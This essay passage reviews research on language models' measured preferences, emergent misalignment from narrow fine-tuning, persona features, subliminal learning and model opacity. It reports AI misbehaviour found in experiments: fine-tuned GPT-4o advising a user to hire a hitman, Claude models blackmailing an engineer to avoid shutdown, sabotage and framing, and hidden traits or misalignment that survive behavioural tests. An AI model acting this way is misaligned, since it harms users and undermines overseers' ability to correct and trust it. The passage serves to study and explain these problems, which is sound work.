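Khan and colleagues attribute the ranking largely to the forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues have a partial reply, based on how models behave when they are indifferent. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two events, it tended to answer "A" whichever event was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a tie, so it cannot produce a consistent ranking. But a very slight inclination can decide a forced choice every time, so a consistent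 ranking need not reflect strong preferences.

The neutral answer isn't obviously more genuine either. "No preference" is the diplomatic answer when the question is about human lives, much as "not enough info" was the safe answer in the bias tests that GPT-4 passed. The format without a neutral option may measure a weak preference, and the format with one may measure a trained reluctance to express that preference. Neither result shows that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person.

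Other changes of format had large effects too. Khan and colleagues put opinion-survey questions to five models and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked the models to answer with a number instead of the option's full text. The models' answers often shifted by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. In another experiment, the models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating greatly changed the models' preferences between letters that stressed long-term and short-term goals, but hardly changed their preferences between letters that expressed different attitudes to hierarchy. Khan and colleagues don't dismiss all such measurements, and they accept that preferences may be stable in narrower circumstances.

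A badly worded prompt can also hide a model's judgment. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) describes a replication of an earlier experiment on moral dilemmas, with four OpenAI models and four versions of each prompt. The utilitarian answer to the trolley problem is to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. With the original prompt, reasoning models looked more utilitarian than GPT-4o. With a prompt free of misleading framing and phrases the models might have memorised, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100 per cent of the time, as the reasoning models did.

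A model's preferences about countries or lives usually show up when people ask it to write something, because people rarely ask about them directly. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether the writing task affects how models rank countries. Five models chose between pairs of countries on questions such as which had "better vibes" or was more democratic. They did this while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The study compared the rankings from every pair of settings for each model and question. The rankings differed significantly in 111 of the 300 comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce about 15. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was the least.

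Compared with its own average, every model favoured richer countries more when it had no writing task and poorer countries more when it was writing a video script. An audit that uses only questions without a writing task would therefore tend to exaggerate a model's preference for rich countries.

Trhlik and colleagues also repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes. The models' broad ordering of kinds of outcome stayed much the same from task to task, but the order within each kind often changed. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equalled one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. It is therefore safer to say that a model ranks one kind of outcome above another than to say how much more it values it.

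### Do the preferences affect anything else?

A model's consistent ranking might still have no effect outside the test that produced it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The choices concerned lives in different countries, lives of people of different religions, animals and political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices not used in the fitting, so the newer models' rankings were also coherent.

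Zhou and Ackerman then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had earlier ranked high or low. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome the sponsor would pay for. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice.

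| Version A of the prompt | Version B | How often the judges preferred A |
|---|---|---|
| Reward that the model had ranked high | Reward that it had ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| Model told that it is "world-class" | Model told that it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Reward is a harmful cause | No reward | 40.5% |

The result for the models' own preferences was indistinguishable from 50 per cent, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models did worse work for generally harmful causes, but they did no better work for the outcomes they had chosen in the test.

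This is good evidence against treating the fitted utilities as goals that a model works towards, but they could still do harm. A model could favour a country in its advice without writing better essays to help it. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

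*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examines real conversations instead of artificial choices, and arranges the values that models express in them into a hierarchy. But users decide what the conversations are about, so a model that helps mainly with job applications will have more chances to express professionalism than mercy. Researchers still need controlled comparisons to find out what causes a value to appear.

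### Where the written rules run out

Many of these judgments concern matters the developer may never have considered. Others arise where the developer wrote guidance that doesn't settle the case. Suppose a specification tells a model to respect users' choices and to care about their long-term interests. A user asks for help with a letter resigning from a secure job to play poker full-time. One model might write the letter, another might add a warning, and a third might first ask about savings, and each response could be justified by a sentence in the specification.

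*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports how 12 leading models responded to more than 300,000 generated scenarios in which they had to put one value ahead of another. The researchers found that model specifications contained principles that contradicted each other, wording that models could interpret in different ways, and guidance too coarse to distinguish a good response from a mediocre one. In scenarios where the models strongly disagreed, their responses violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as in other scenarios.

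Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, because developers can look for it without first deciding what the right answer is. It doesn't prove there is a gap. Models from different companies may disagree because their developers wanted different things, and an ambiguous rule makes violations harder to identify. Even so, the models' choices were not random. Each family of models had its own tendency to put some values before others, even though their training had similar aims. In the poker case, a model that usually puts autonomy first would write the letter, although no one had decided that it should.

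### Inherited from text or added by later training?

Resnik argues that harmful bias is an unavoidable result of learning from human writing. He compares three statements about nurses that are true on average in the United States. The first is that nurses work in healthcare, which is part of what "nurse" means. The second is that they are likely to wear blue at work, which is just a fact about the present. The third, that they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, is also a fact about the present, but it would be wrong to assume on that basis that a woman at a party is a nurse. Pretraining rewards a model for learning all three patterns and gives it no way to tell which it should not use. Resnik thinks later training can change a model's answers to direct questions, but that the bias remains in its internal representations and can reappear elsewhere.

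The word-association results fit this account, since they came from models that had already been through such training. Mazeika and colleagues also suspect that the preferences they measured come from pretraining. More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different companies, and those companies pretrain on much of the same text. But all the models they compared were chat models, which had also gone through broadly similar later training, so the similarity alone doesn't show which stage produced it.

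Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version is more informative. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) did this for political views in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*. They first gave seven chat models a dozen standard ideology questionnaires. Most leaned left of their own estimates of the typical American view, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no measurable lean. ChatGPT chose the liberal answer to all ten questions on a Pew Research Center scale. All seven models ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, an order that psychologists associate with liberals.

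Neuman and colleagues compared base models with fine-tuned versions and found that fine-tuning generally increased the liberal lean. They think that the training text already leans liberal, and that human raters then reward answers that avoid harm and include everyone. A rater can do this without any political aim, by preferring the kinder of two replies. These results come from questionnaires, so they are better evidence of a model's stated views than of how it would treat a conservative job applicant.

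Developers can also deliberately change a model's preferences through later training. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly on questions it had not seen rose from 73 to 91 per cent. This suggests that a preference that began in pretraining need not be permanent. But the new questions were of the same kind as those used in training, so the result doesn't rule out Resnik's worry that the old preference survives elsewhere.

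When the finished Olmo 3 model writes about a female nurse, it may do so partly because of stereotypes in its base model and partly because later training made it write about women more often.

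## How can training teach a model what its data never says?

Counting the pronouns that follow "nurse" in a model's training text can reveal the pattern behind its gender stereotype about nurses. Some tendencies are much harder to trace because no document in the training data states or exemplifies them. Researchers have deliberately produced such tendencies using fine-tuning data they fully controlled, and have found at least three ways this happens.

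### Working out a city from its distances

Developers may try to keep a dangerous fact out of a model by deleting every document that states it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used a harmless fact to test whether a model could still piece it together from indirect evidence. They renamed Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, to answer questions about the city's distance and direction from other cities. One training answer put it 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. None of the examples gave the city's real name or anything else about it.

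A single distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually rules one of them out. Together the examples determine the answer, though none reveals it alone. Treutlein and colleagues used only reference cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a model could not guess the answer from a nearby one. They also added small errors to the distances in case the model had memorised the true ones.

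The researchers trained ten copies of the model, each on five hidden cities with 5,045 examples per city. When asked which city a code name stood for, the copies answered correctly 56 per cent of the time. They could also combine the answer with information from earlier training. Given a choice between a food from the hidden city's country and foods from neighbouring countries, they assigned the right one an average probability of 57 per cent.

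A model that answers "Paris" to every question about an unknown city would sometimes be right by luck. To allow for this, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the copies gave the same answers to questions about the other hidden cities, and the copies' real scores were consistently higher than this baseline. They also put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not trained on them, and it essentially failed when it had to answer without reasoning in writing. The fine-tuned copies had therefore probably worked out the cities during training, rather than recalling distances and doing the geometry when asked.

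Another experiment by Treutlein and colleagues is closer to the nurse example, because the hidden fact was a ratio. The models trained on the results of coin flips and had to learn whether a coin came up heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often failed to state the right figure, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70 per cent coin did. From this difference alone, the researchers could identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Training had combined evidence from more than a hundred examples, each of which provided almost no information by itself.

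The ability was unreliable. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions could write down a simple rule such as x + 14 and work backwards from an output to its input, but struggled with more complicated rules. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to piece together anything really dangerous. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, so the performance of 2024 models is poor evidence of what later ones can infer.

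### From insecure code to advice about murder

The distances imply that City 50337 is Paris, but in other experiments models have drawn lessons that their fine-tuning data do not imply at all. Betley, Warncke and colleagues report the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), a Nature article that extends work they first released in February 2025.

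Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each reply contained only code with a security flaw, with no warning to the user. As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, but its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm and discard incoherent ones. The original GPT-4o never gave a harmful answer. The fine-tuned version did so 20 per cent of the time, and a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 about half the time. One answer suggested that a bored user try the expired medicines in the bathroom cabinet, and another advised a user who was tired of their husband to consider hiring a hitman.

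The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want. They ran three controls to find out what in the training had caused it. They trained some models on secure code, some on replies that complied with harmful requests, and some on the same insecure code, except that the user asked for it, for example to teach a security class. None of these models became misaligned in the same broad way.

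The teaching control is the most informative because the flawed code was identical and only the request differed, so insecure code alone cannot explain the harmful answers. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention behind the code matters. A flaw that would harm a stranger if a programmer slipped it into their project is helpful to a teacher who asked for a flawed example.

To test whether the problem comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant, the researchers fine-tuned a base model from Alibaba. It then answered every question with code, so they disguised their questions as parts of a web-programming task. The base model also gave harmful answers, at a higher rate than the finished assistant, although it was sometimes hard to tell whether an answer was malicious or just more insecure code.

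The trait also spread unevenly. In a variant of the experiment, GPT-4o trained on 14,927 number sequences that another copy had written after being told to be evil. The training data left out that instruction but often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The model gave the most harmful answers when a question had the same format as the training examples, so a safety test that used ordinary questions could miss much of the problem.

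### Harmless data with broad effects

This kind of spread can happen without malicious data. Researchers have found that a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds will also say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Training on bird names taught the model to answer as if it were the 19th century. Results like this are known as weird generalization.

Political views can spread in the same way. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions about economics with answers that leaned either right or left. Although the answers were factually defensible and passed a moderation filter, the models' views shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. They report that 200 dry questions were enough to cause this. They found similar shifts with data a company might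 use, such as answers about workplace policy or personal finance.

A firm could therefore change a model's opinions on prison sentences by training it to answer the firm's employees' questions. It would have no obvious reason to test for this. The new opinions would be entirely unspecified, since the firm's examples would never mention the subject.

### Which character would write this reply?

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and later training determines which of them the assistant is. Marks and colleagues therefore predict what a model will learn from an example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that request, and they expect training to make the assistant more like that character.

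The reasoning resembles the way a detective updates a list of suspects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model starts with a probability of 1 per cent that the assistant is malicious and 99 per cent that it is helpful. A malicious assistant would put a flaw in its code half the time, and a helpful one would do so by mistake 1 per cent of the time. After one flawed reply, the odds of malice to helpfulness are

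(0.01 × 0.5) : (0.99 × 0.01),

or about 1 to 2. After a second flawed reply they are about 25 to 1. But if a teacher has asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it, say 90 per cent of the time. The two 0.9s cancel out and the odds stay at 1 to 99, no matter how many examples follow. This would explain why the requested code did so little damage. It would also explain the birds, because someone who uses archaic names for them probably lives in the nineteenth century.

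But the calculation is too simple. It would make malice almost certain after 6,000 flawed replies, but GPT-4o gave harmful answers only a fifth of the time. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of their view, in which fine-tuning only reweights characters the model already knows, and consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) provides more direct support by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after it became misaligned. One feature that had grown stronger, which the paper calls the "toxic persona" feature, also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Amplifying it made models more misaligned, and suppressing it made them less so. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could also reverse the misalignment, even if the data was unrelated to ethics.

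In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four models whose weights are public. Amplifying a single feature made an aligned model give harmful answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents of the kind used in pretraining for text connected with the features, and kept finding stories about villains and domination. If they are right, the model had learned what a villain is like from fiction and web pages long before it was trained on the insecure code.

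### Is the broad lesson simply easier to learn?

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies two explanations of emergent misalignment that do not involve a persona. It also points out that some persona explanations rest only on correlations, while others, including that of Wang and colleagues, rest on experiments that changed a feature and observed the effect.

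*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises a rival explanation from Soligo and colleagues, who argue that models learn the broad trait because the training algorithm can find it more easily than the narrow one. To behave badly only when writing code, a model has to learn both the bad behaviour and when to apply it. If a change to one existing feature produces bad behaviour everywhere, that change may lower the loss faster.

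In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the training schedule to look for a version of the model that had learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a similar result across several models. When training changed all of a model's layers, the amount it learned of the narrow task predicted almost perfectly how far the behaviour spread (R² = 0.97). Adjusting the training settings could reduce the spread, but generally only by making the model learn less of the task.

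The same study found that when training changed only the last three layers, models could learn the task without the unsafe behaviour spreading. Narrow learning is therefore possible, but ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't produce it.

The two explanations are compatible. Ease of learning would explain why training favours a broad change, and the persona selection model describes what that change is. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) combines them by treating features like "evil" as gateways, which training shifts because this lowers the loss more efficiently than learning the narrow behaviour would.

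Advocates of the persona view also disagree about how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character accounts for. Marks and colleagues describe a range of positions. At one end, the model is like an alien creature that plays the assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among characters to serve a goal none of them has, such as keeping users engaged for as long as possible.

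An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, is hard to fit into the simplest version. Marks and colleagues had the model continue an unfinished message in which a user promised to flip a coin, then ask for a probability calculation if it came up heads or for help poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many such messages, it regularly favoured the outcome that led to a task it preferred, while its base model mostly gave each side a probability of about 50 per cent. The assistant's preferences had affected text that the model was writing as the user.

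Marks and colleagues don't think this settles the matter. They also discuss mistakes that no human character would make, such as insisting that 3 + 5 = 8 is wrong and then agreeing that it is right. They attribute these to a model portraying a character badly. That may well be true, but this explanation makes it hard to say what behaviour would count against the persona selection model, so its predictions about new training data are a better test.

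*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) predicts that behaviour a model learns while playing another character should spread less the further that character is from the default assistant. Experiments with four behaviours and two models matched this prediction. The characters came from fixed system prompts, so it is unclear whether the rule holds for other kinds of context.

Training can contain a trait without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues, whose work *Knowingly Wrong* also describes, tried three supposed remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in other data, training the model on harmless examples afterwards, and wording the training requests so that the bad behaviour was acceptable. Each made the model look well aligned on general tests, but it still misbehaved when a prompt resembled its original training data.

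### Can good behaviour spread in the same way?

Training on good examples might make a model more trustworthy, just as training on bad code can make one malicious. Anthropic had reason to try this, because in fictional tests its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on several sets of examples. They then measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

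| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model faces similar temptations and resists | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| It resists and discusses its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| It advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The examples in the second row were the most similar to the test, and all of them showed the right behaviour, but they helped little. The advice in the last row was far less similar, since the user faced the temptation rather than the model, but it worked as well as 28 times as much text of the other kind.

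Most of the effect came from the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing these examples, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left this step out, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. In other experiments, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent after they trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, though the stories were not about blackmail.

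The persona selection model offers a possible reason. A principled assistant would refuse to blackmail an engineer, but so would one that had only learned to pass that kind of test. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of which one is speaking, and a thoughtful explanation is stronger evidence. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude misbehaved much more in one scenario when the AI in it had a different name, as if the good behaviour belonged partly to a character called Claude. They say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

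Other evidence is less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents that portrayed AIs as either aligned or misaligned, before training it to reason through problems. The documents about misaligned AIs made it worse on closely related tests, but this effect usually disappeared after the reasoning training. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made no substantial difference. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning. The companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

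Good behaviour can also stay confined to situations like those in the training examples. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models to resist temptations similar to those in a test, the models misbehaved less on the test but no less in automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such examples and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

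This narrowness conflicts less with emergent misalignment than it may seem, because the insecure code also had patchy effects. Four out of five of GPT-4o's answers remained harmless. But an unwanted trait is a problem even if it appears in a fifth of cases, while developers need a good one to appear nearly every time.

### A preference for owls in a list of numbers

In all these experiments, there is at least some visible connection between the training data and the result, such as between flawed code and ill will. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a case with no visible connection. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on those numbers, without the instruction about owls. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it had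 picked up the teacher's preference for owls.

In the version published in Nature in April 2026, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students that have picked up a preference for owls also mention them unprompted in answers to everyday questions.

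Cloud and colleagues tried to remove any hints of the teacher's trait from the numbers. They kept only replies in a strict numerical format. When the teacher was misaligned instead of fond of owls, they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, which had appeared often in the experiment with the evil instruction. The student became misaligned anyway. The researchers looked through many examples by hand and asked language models to identify the hidden trait, but neither method found it reliably. Traits also passed through code and through solutions to mathematics problems, even when the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless.

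The strongest evidence that the numbers contain no ordinary message is that their effect depends on which model the student is based on. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the sequences had alluded to owls, they should have affected the Qwen student too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

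The effect also occurs without language. Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher network had the usual ten outputs, one for each digit, plus extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a student network with the same starting weights to copy only the extra outputs, using images that were not handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits even though it had never seen one or received any of the teacher's digit scores.

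### Why copying numbers moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount D, a list with one number for each weight. Consider the models' outputs for the training prompts, such as the number sequences, and let J be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JD.

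The student trains to close this gap. If its loss is half the squared length of the gap, a small training step changes its weights by

M = s × Jᵀ J D,

where s is the size of the step and Jᵀ is the table J with its rows and columns swapped. To find out whether M points towards the teacher, multiply each entry of M by the matching entry of D and add up the results. This sum, the inner product, is positive if the two changes point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in opposite ones. Here it equals

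D · M = s × (JD) · (JD) = s × |JD|².

The square of a length is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher. It moves partly towards the teacher unless JD is zero, which would mean the teacher's change had no effect on its number sequences. The subject of the prompts is not part of the calculation.

For example, if a model has two weights and one output, and D is (0.1, 0.2) and J is (3, 1), then JD is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With s at 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.15, 0.05). The inner product of this change with D is 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.025, which equals 0.1 × 0.5².

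A student that moves towards the teacher overall may still not acquire a particular trait. Suppose that a model's liking for owls falls by 2 for each unit of the first weight and rises by 4 for each unit of the second. The teacher's change raises the liking by 0.6, but the student's change lowers it by 0.1. The student is guaranteed to like owls more if D was itself a small training step that made the teacher like owls more. D then points in the direction that raises the liking fastest, so any small move with a positive inner product with D also raises it.

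*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) uses similar reasoning to explain the digit network. The extra outputs and the digit outputs depend on the same internal layers, so when the student adjusts those layers to copy the extra outputs, its digit outputs also change. In the simplest one-step case, they cannot move away from the correct answer.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only one very small training step, while real training takes many. It also gives no lower limit on how far the student moves, so it cannot explain why the preference for owls became so strong. The calculation assumes that the student sees the teacher's exact outputs, but the language models trained on sampled numbers, which reveal the underlying probabilities only roughly. If teacher and student start with different weights, their Jacobians differ and the formula no longer contains a square, so the inner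 product can be negative.

The most awkward gap is that the theorem, strictly speaking, doesn't cover the owl experiment itself. That teacher had only been told to love owls, so its weights had not changed and D was zero.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that instructing a teacher model to love owls acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. Training a student model on the teacher's sequences changes the student's weights so that its own activations shift in the same direction. Students learned the vector for every trait in the study, even when they showed no sign of the trait. They tended to show a trait when adding its vector directly to a model also produced it. A student could therefore pass a behavioural test even though training had built the teacher's vector into its weights.

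*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) provides further evidence that meaning plays little part. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student increased the transfer, by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama. If the transfer had relied on what the numbers meant, the noise should have weakened it.

Researchers usually need tens of thousands of sequences to produce the effect. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) compares the student's task to recovering a signal from noisy measurements. Each sequence contains very little information about the teacher's vector, and small errors can build up over training and move the student away from it. A statistical correction for the noise brought the student's vector much closer to the teacher's.

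Parts of the mechanism are still in dispute. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes a proposal that the preference is transmitted at particular points in a sequence, where a teacher that preferred a different animal would have chosen another number. It also reports conflicting results on the training algorithm. One group found that transfer required Adam, a popular algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and that plain gradient descent failed. Another group achieved transfer with plain gradient descent, the method used in the theorem.

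The rule about shared base models also has exceptions. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits can pass between different models if the teacher answers prompts on a wide range of subjects instead of only continuing numbers. The theorem cannot explain these cases because it applies only to models that share a starting point.

### Was the trait in the data all along?

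Paris was in the data in a fairly ordinary sense, because someone with a globe and a list of the distances could identify the city without using the model.

The 6,000 pieces of insecure code contained no advice about hitmen. The model connected the flaws in the code with other kinds of harm because of what it had already learned. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers took versions of a model from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some versions became more misaligned and others became slightly safer. The misalignment therefore depended on both the data and the weights, and inspecting the data alone could at most have raised a suspicion of it.

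The numbers contained the preference for owls in the sense that training on them caused it in the student, since numbers from a teacher without a favourite animal did not have the same effect. But a student acquires the preference only if its weights are close to those the teacher started from, much as a coded telegram can be read only with the key.

In a related technique called logit-linear selection, researchers give the teacher a preference, have it score existing examples instead of writing new ones, and train the student on those that best match the preference. Each example may be harmless and may have been written before the teacher existed. The preference lies only in which examples the researchers kept, so a developer could read all of them and still not know what the student would learn.

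## What does "we cannot fully explain how models work" mean?

Developers openly admit that they don't fully understand how their models work, but their statements refer to more than one gap in their knowledge.

### What developers have said

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote about models in general that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He also wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, no one knows "at a specific or precise level" why it picks certain words over others.

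Journalists tend to treat these two claims as one. A 2025 instalment of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a 2024 summit in Geneva, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." The reporters also asked ChatGPT about the problem, and its response was that OpenAI had no explanations people could understand for why a model produces particular outputs. Someone at the company confirmed this.

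Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". The quotation comes from *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it. That gives them a reason to stress how little anyone knows, but the companies building AI agree with them on this point.

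The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of models' hidden logic. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any researcher in the field should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later admitted that it wasn't true.

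In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* again reported that developers don't fully understand their AI. That week, Altman wrote in a preview of the model GPT-6 Astra that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". His statement concerns what AI will do to the world, which is a separate question from how models work. Someone could understand a model completely without foreseeing its effects.

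### What can people know about a model?

Developers know some things about their models perfectly and others hardly at all.

| What there is to know | How well developers know it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture, such as the number of layers and how they connect | Completely | They wrote the code for it |
| The arithmetic of one run | Completely, if they record it | A computer can save every activation |
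| The training procedure | Well as a method, poorly in its effects | They choose the data, loss and rewards, but cannot follow how trillions of predictions shaped the weights |
| The learned algorithm, meaning the method by which the weights turn inputs into outputs | In fragments | No one wrote it, and researchers have worked out only parts of it |
| Behaviour on inputs that no one has tried | Roughly | Tests are a good guide to similar inputs and a poor one to unfamiliar inputs |
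| The reason for one output | Sometimes, and usually in part | Changing the input can show what mattered, but not how |

Knowing every step of a model's computation doesn't necessarily explain its output. The larger Olmo 3 model does roughly one multiplication for each of its 32 billion weights to compute one token. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 1,000 years to check a single token. They would then know that every step was correct, but they still couldn't say why the model had written "she" instead of "he".

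The table describes what developers know, and other people usually know less. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites three reasons why a system may be opaque: it is too complex, the person looking at it lacks the technical training, or its owner keeps it secret. The owner of COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, keeps it secret, although its documentation suggests it is not especially complex. Publishing COMPAS would remove most of its opacity, but Olmo 3 is still opaque even though its weights and data are already public.

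### Opaque to whom?

Well before chatbots existed, philosophers were discussing computations that no one can follow. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These are, roughly, the parts that bear on what she wants to know or justify. The process is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

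On this definition, a model is opaque only to a particular person, at a particular time, and with respect to a particular question. Humphreys notes that even in a mathematical proof, one reader may regard a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to state. A customer who wants to know whether a chatbot can translate Polish can ignore nearly everything that an interpretability researcher cares about.

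Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque because no human could examine and justify every step. He also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on why a complete record might not help. If a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, the result would be "a mountain of computer tape", and no one would know how to find the water's turbulence or temperature in it. A full list of a model's activations presents the same difficulty.

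It is less clear that language models are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. People can't check every multiplication, but they may not need to if far fewer facts would answer their question. *Opacity thought through* proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition allows for degrees of opacity, so it fits the word "fully" in the developers' statements better than an all-or-nothing definition does.

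### The algorithm, the code and the run

Humphreys describes opaque computations as too fast and complex for people to follow. Creel replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed isn't the problem, since even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, but anyone can examine the code and logs afterwards. She separates three kinds of knowledge people might want.

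Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Climate models can lack it even though people wrote every line, because programmers have patched them over the years with fixes that work but have no basis in theory. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Cosmologists found they lacked it when they ran the same model in two standard software packages, got different results and traced some of the differences to coding errors.

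Run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run of a program, including what hardware and input data it used. Scientists who fly telescopes on balloons need this because cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the measurements, and reading the program would not reveal such an error.

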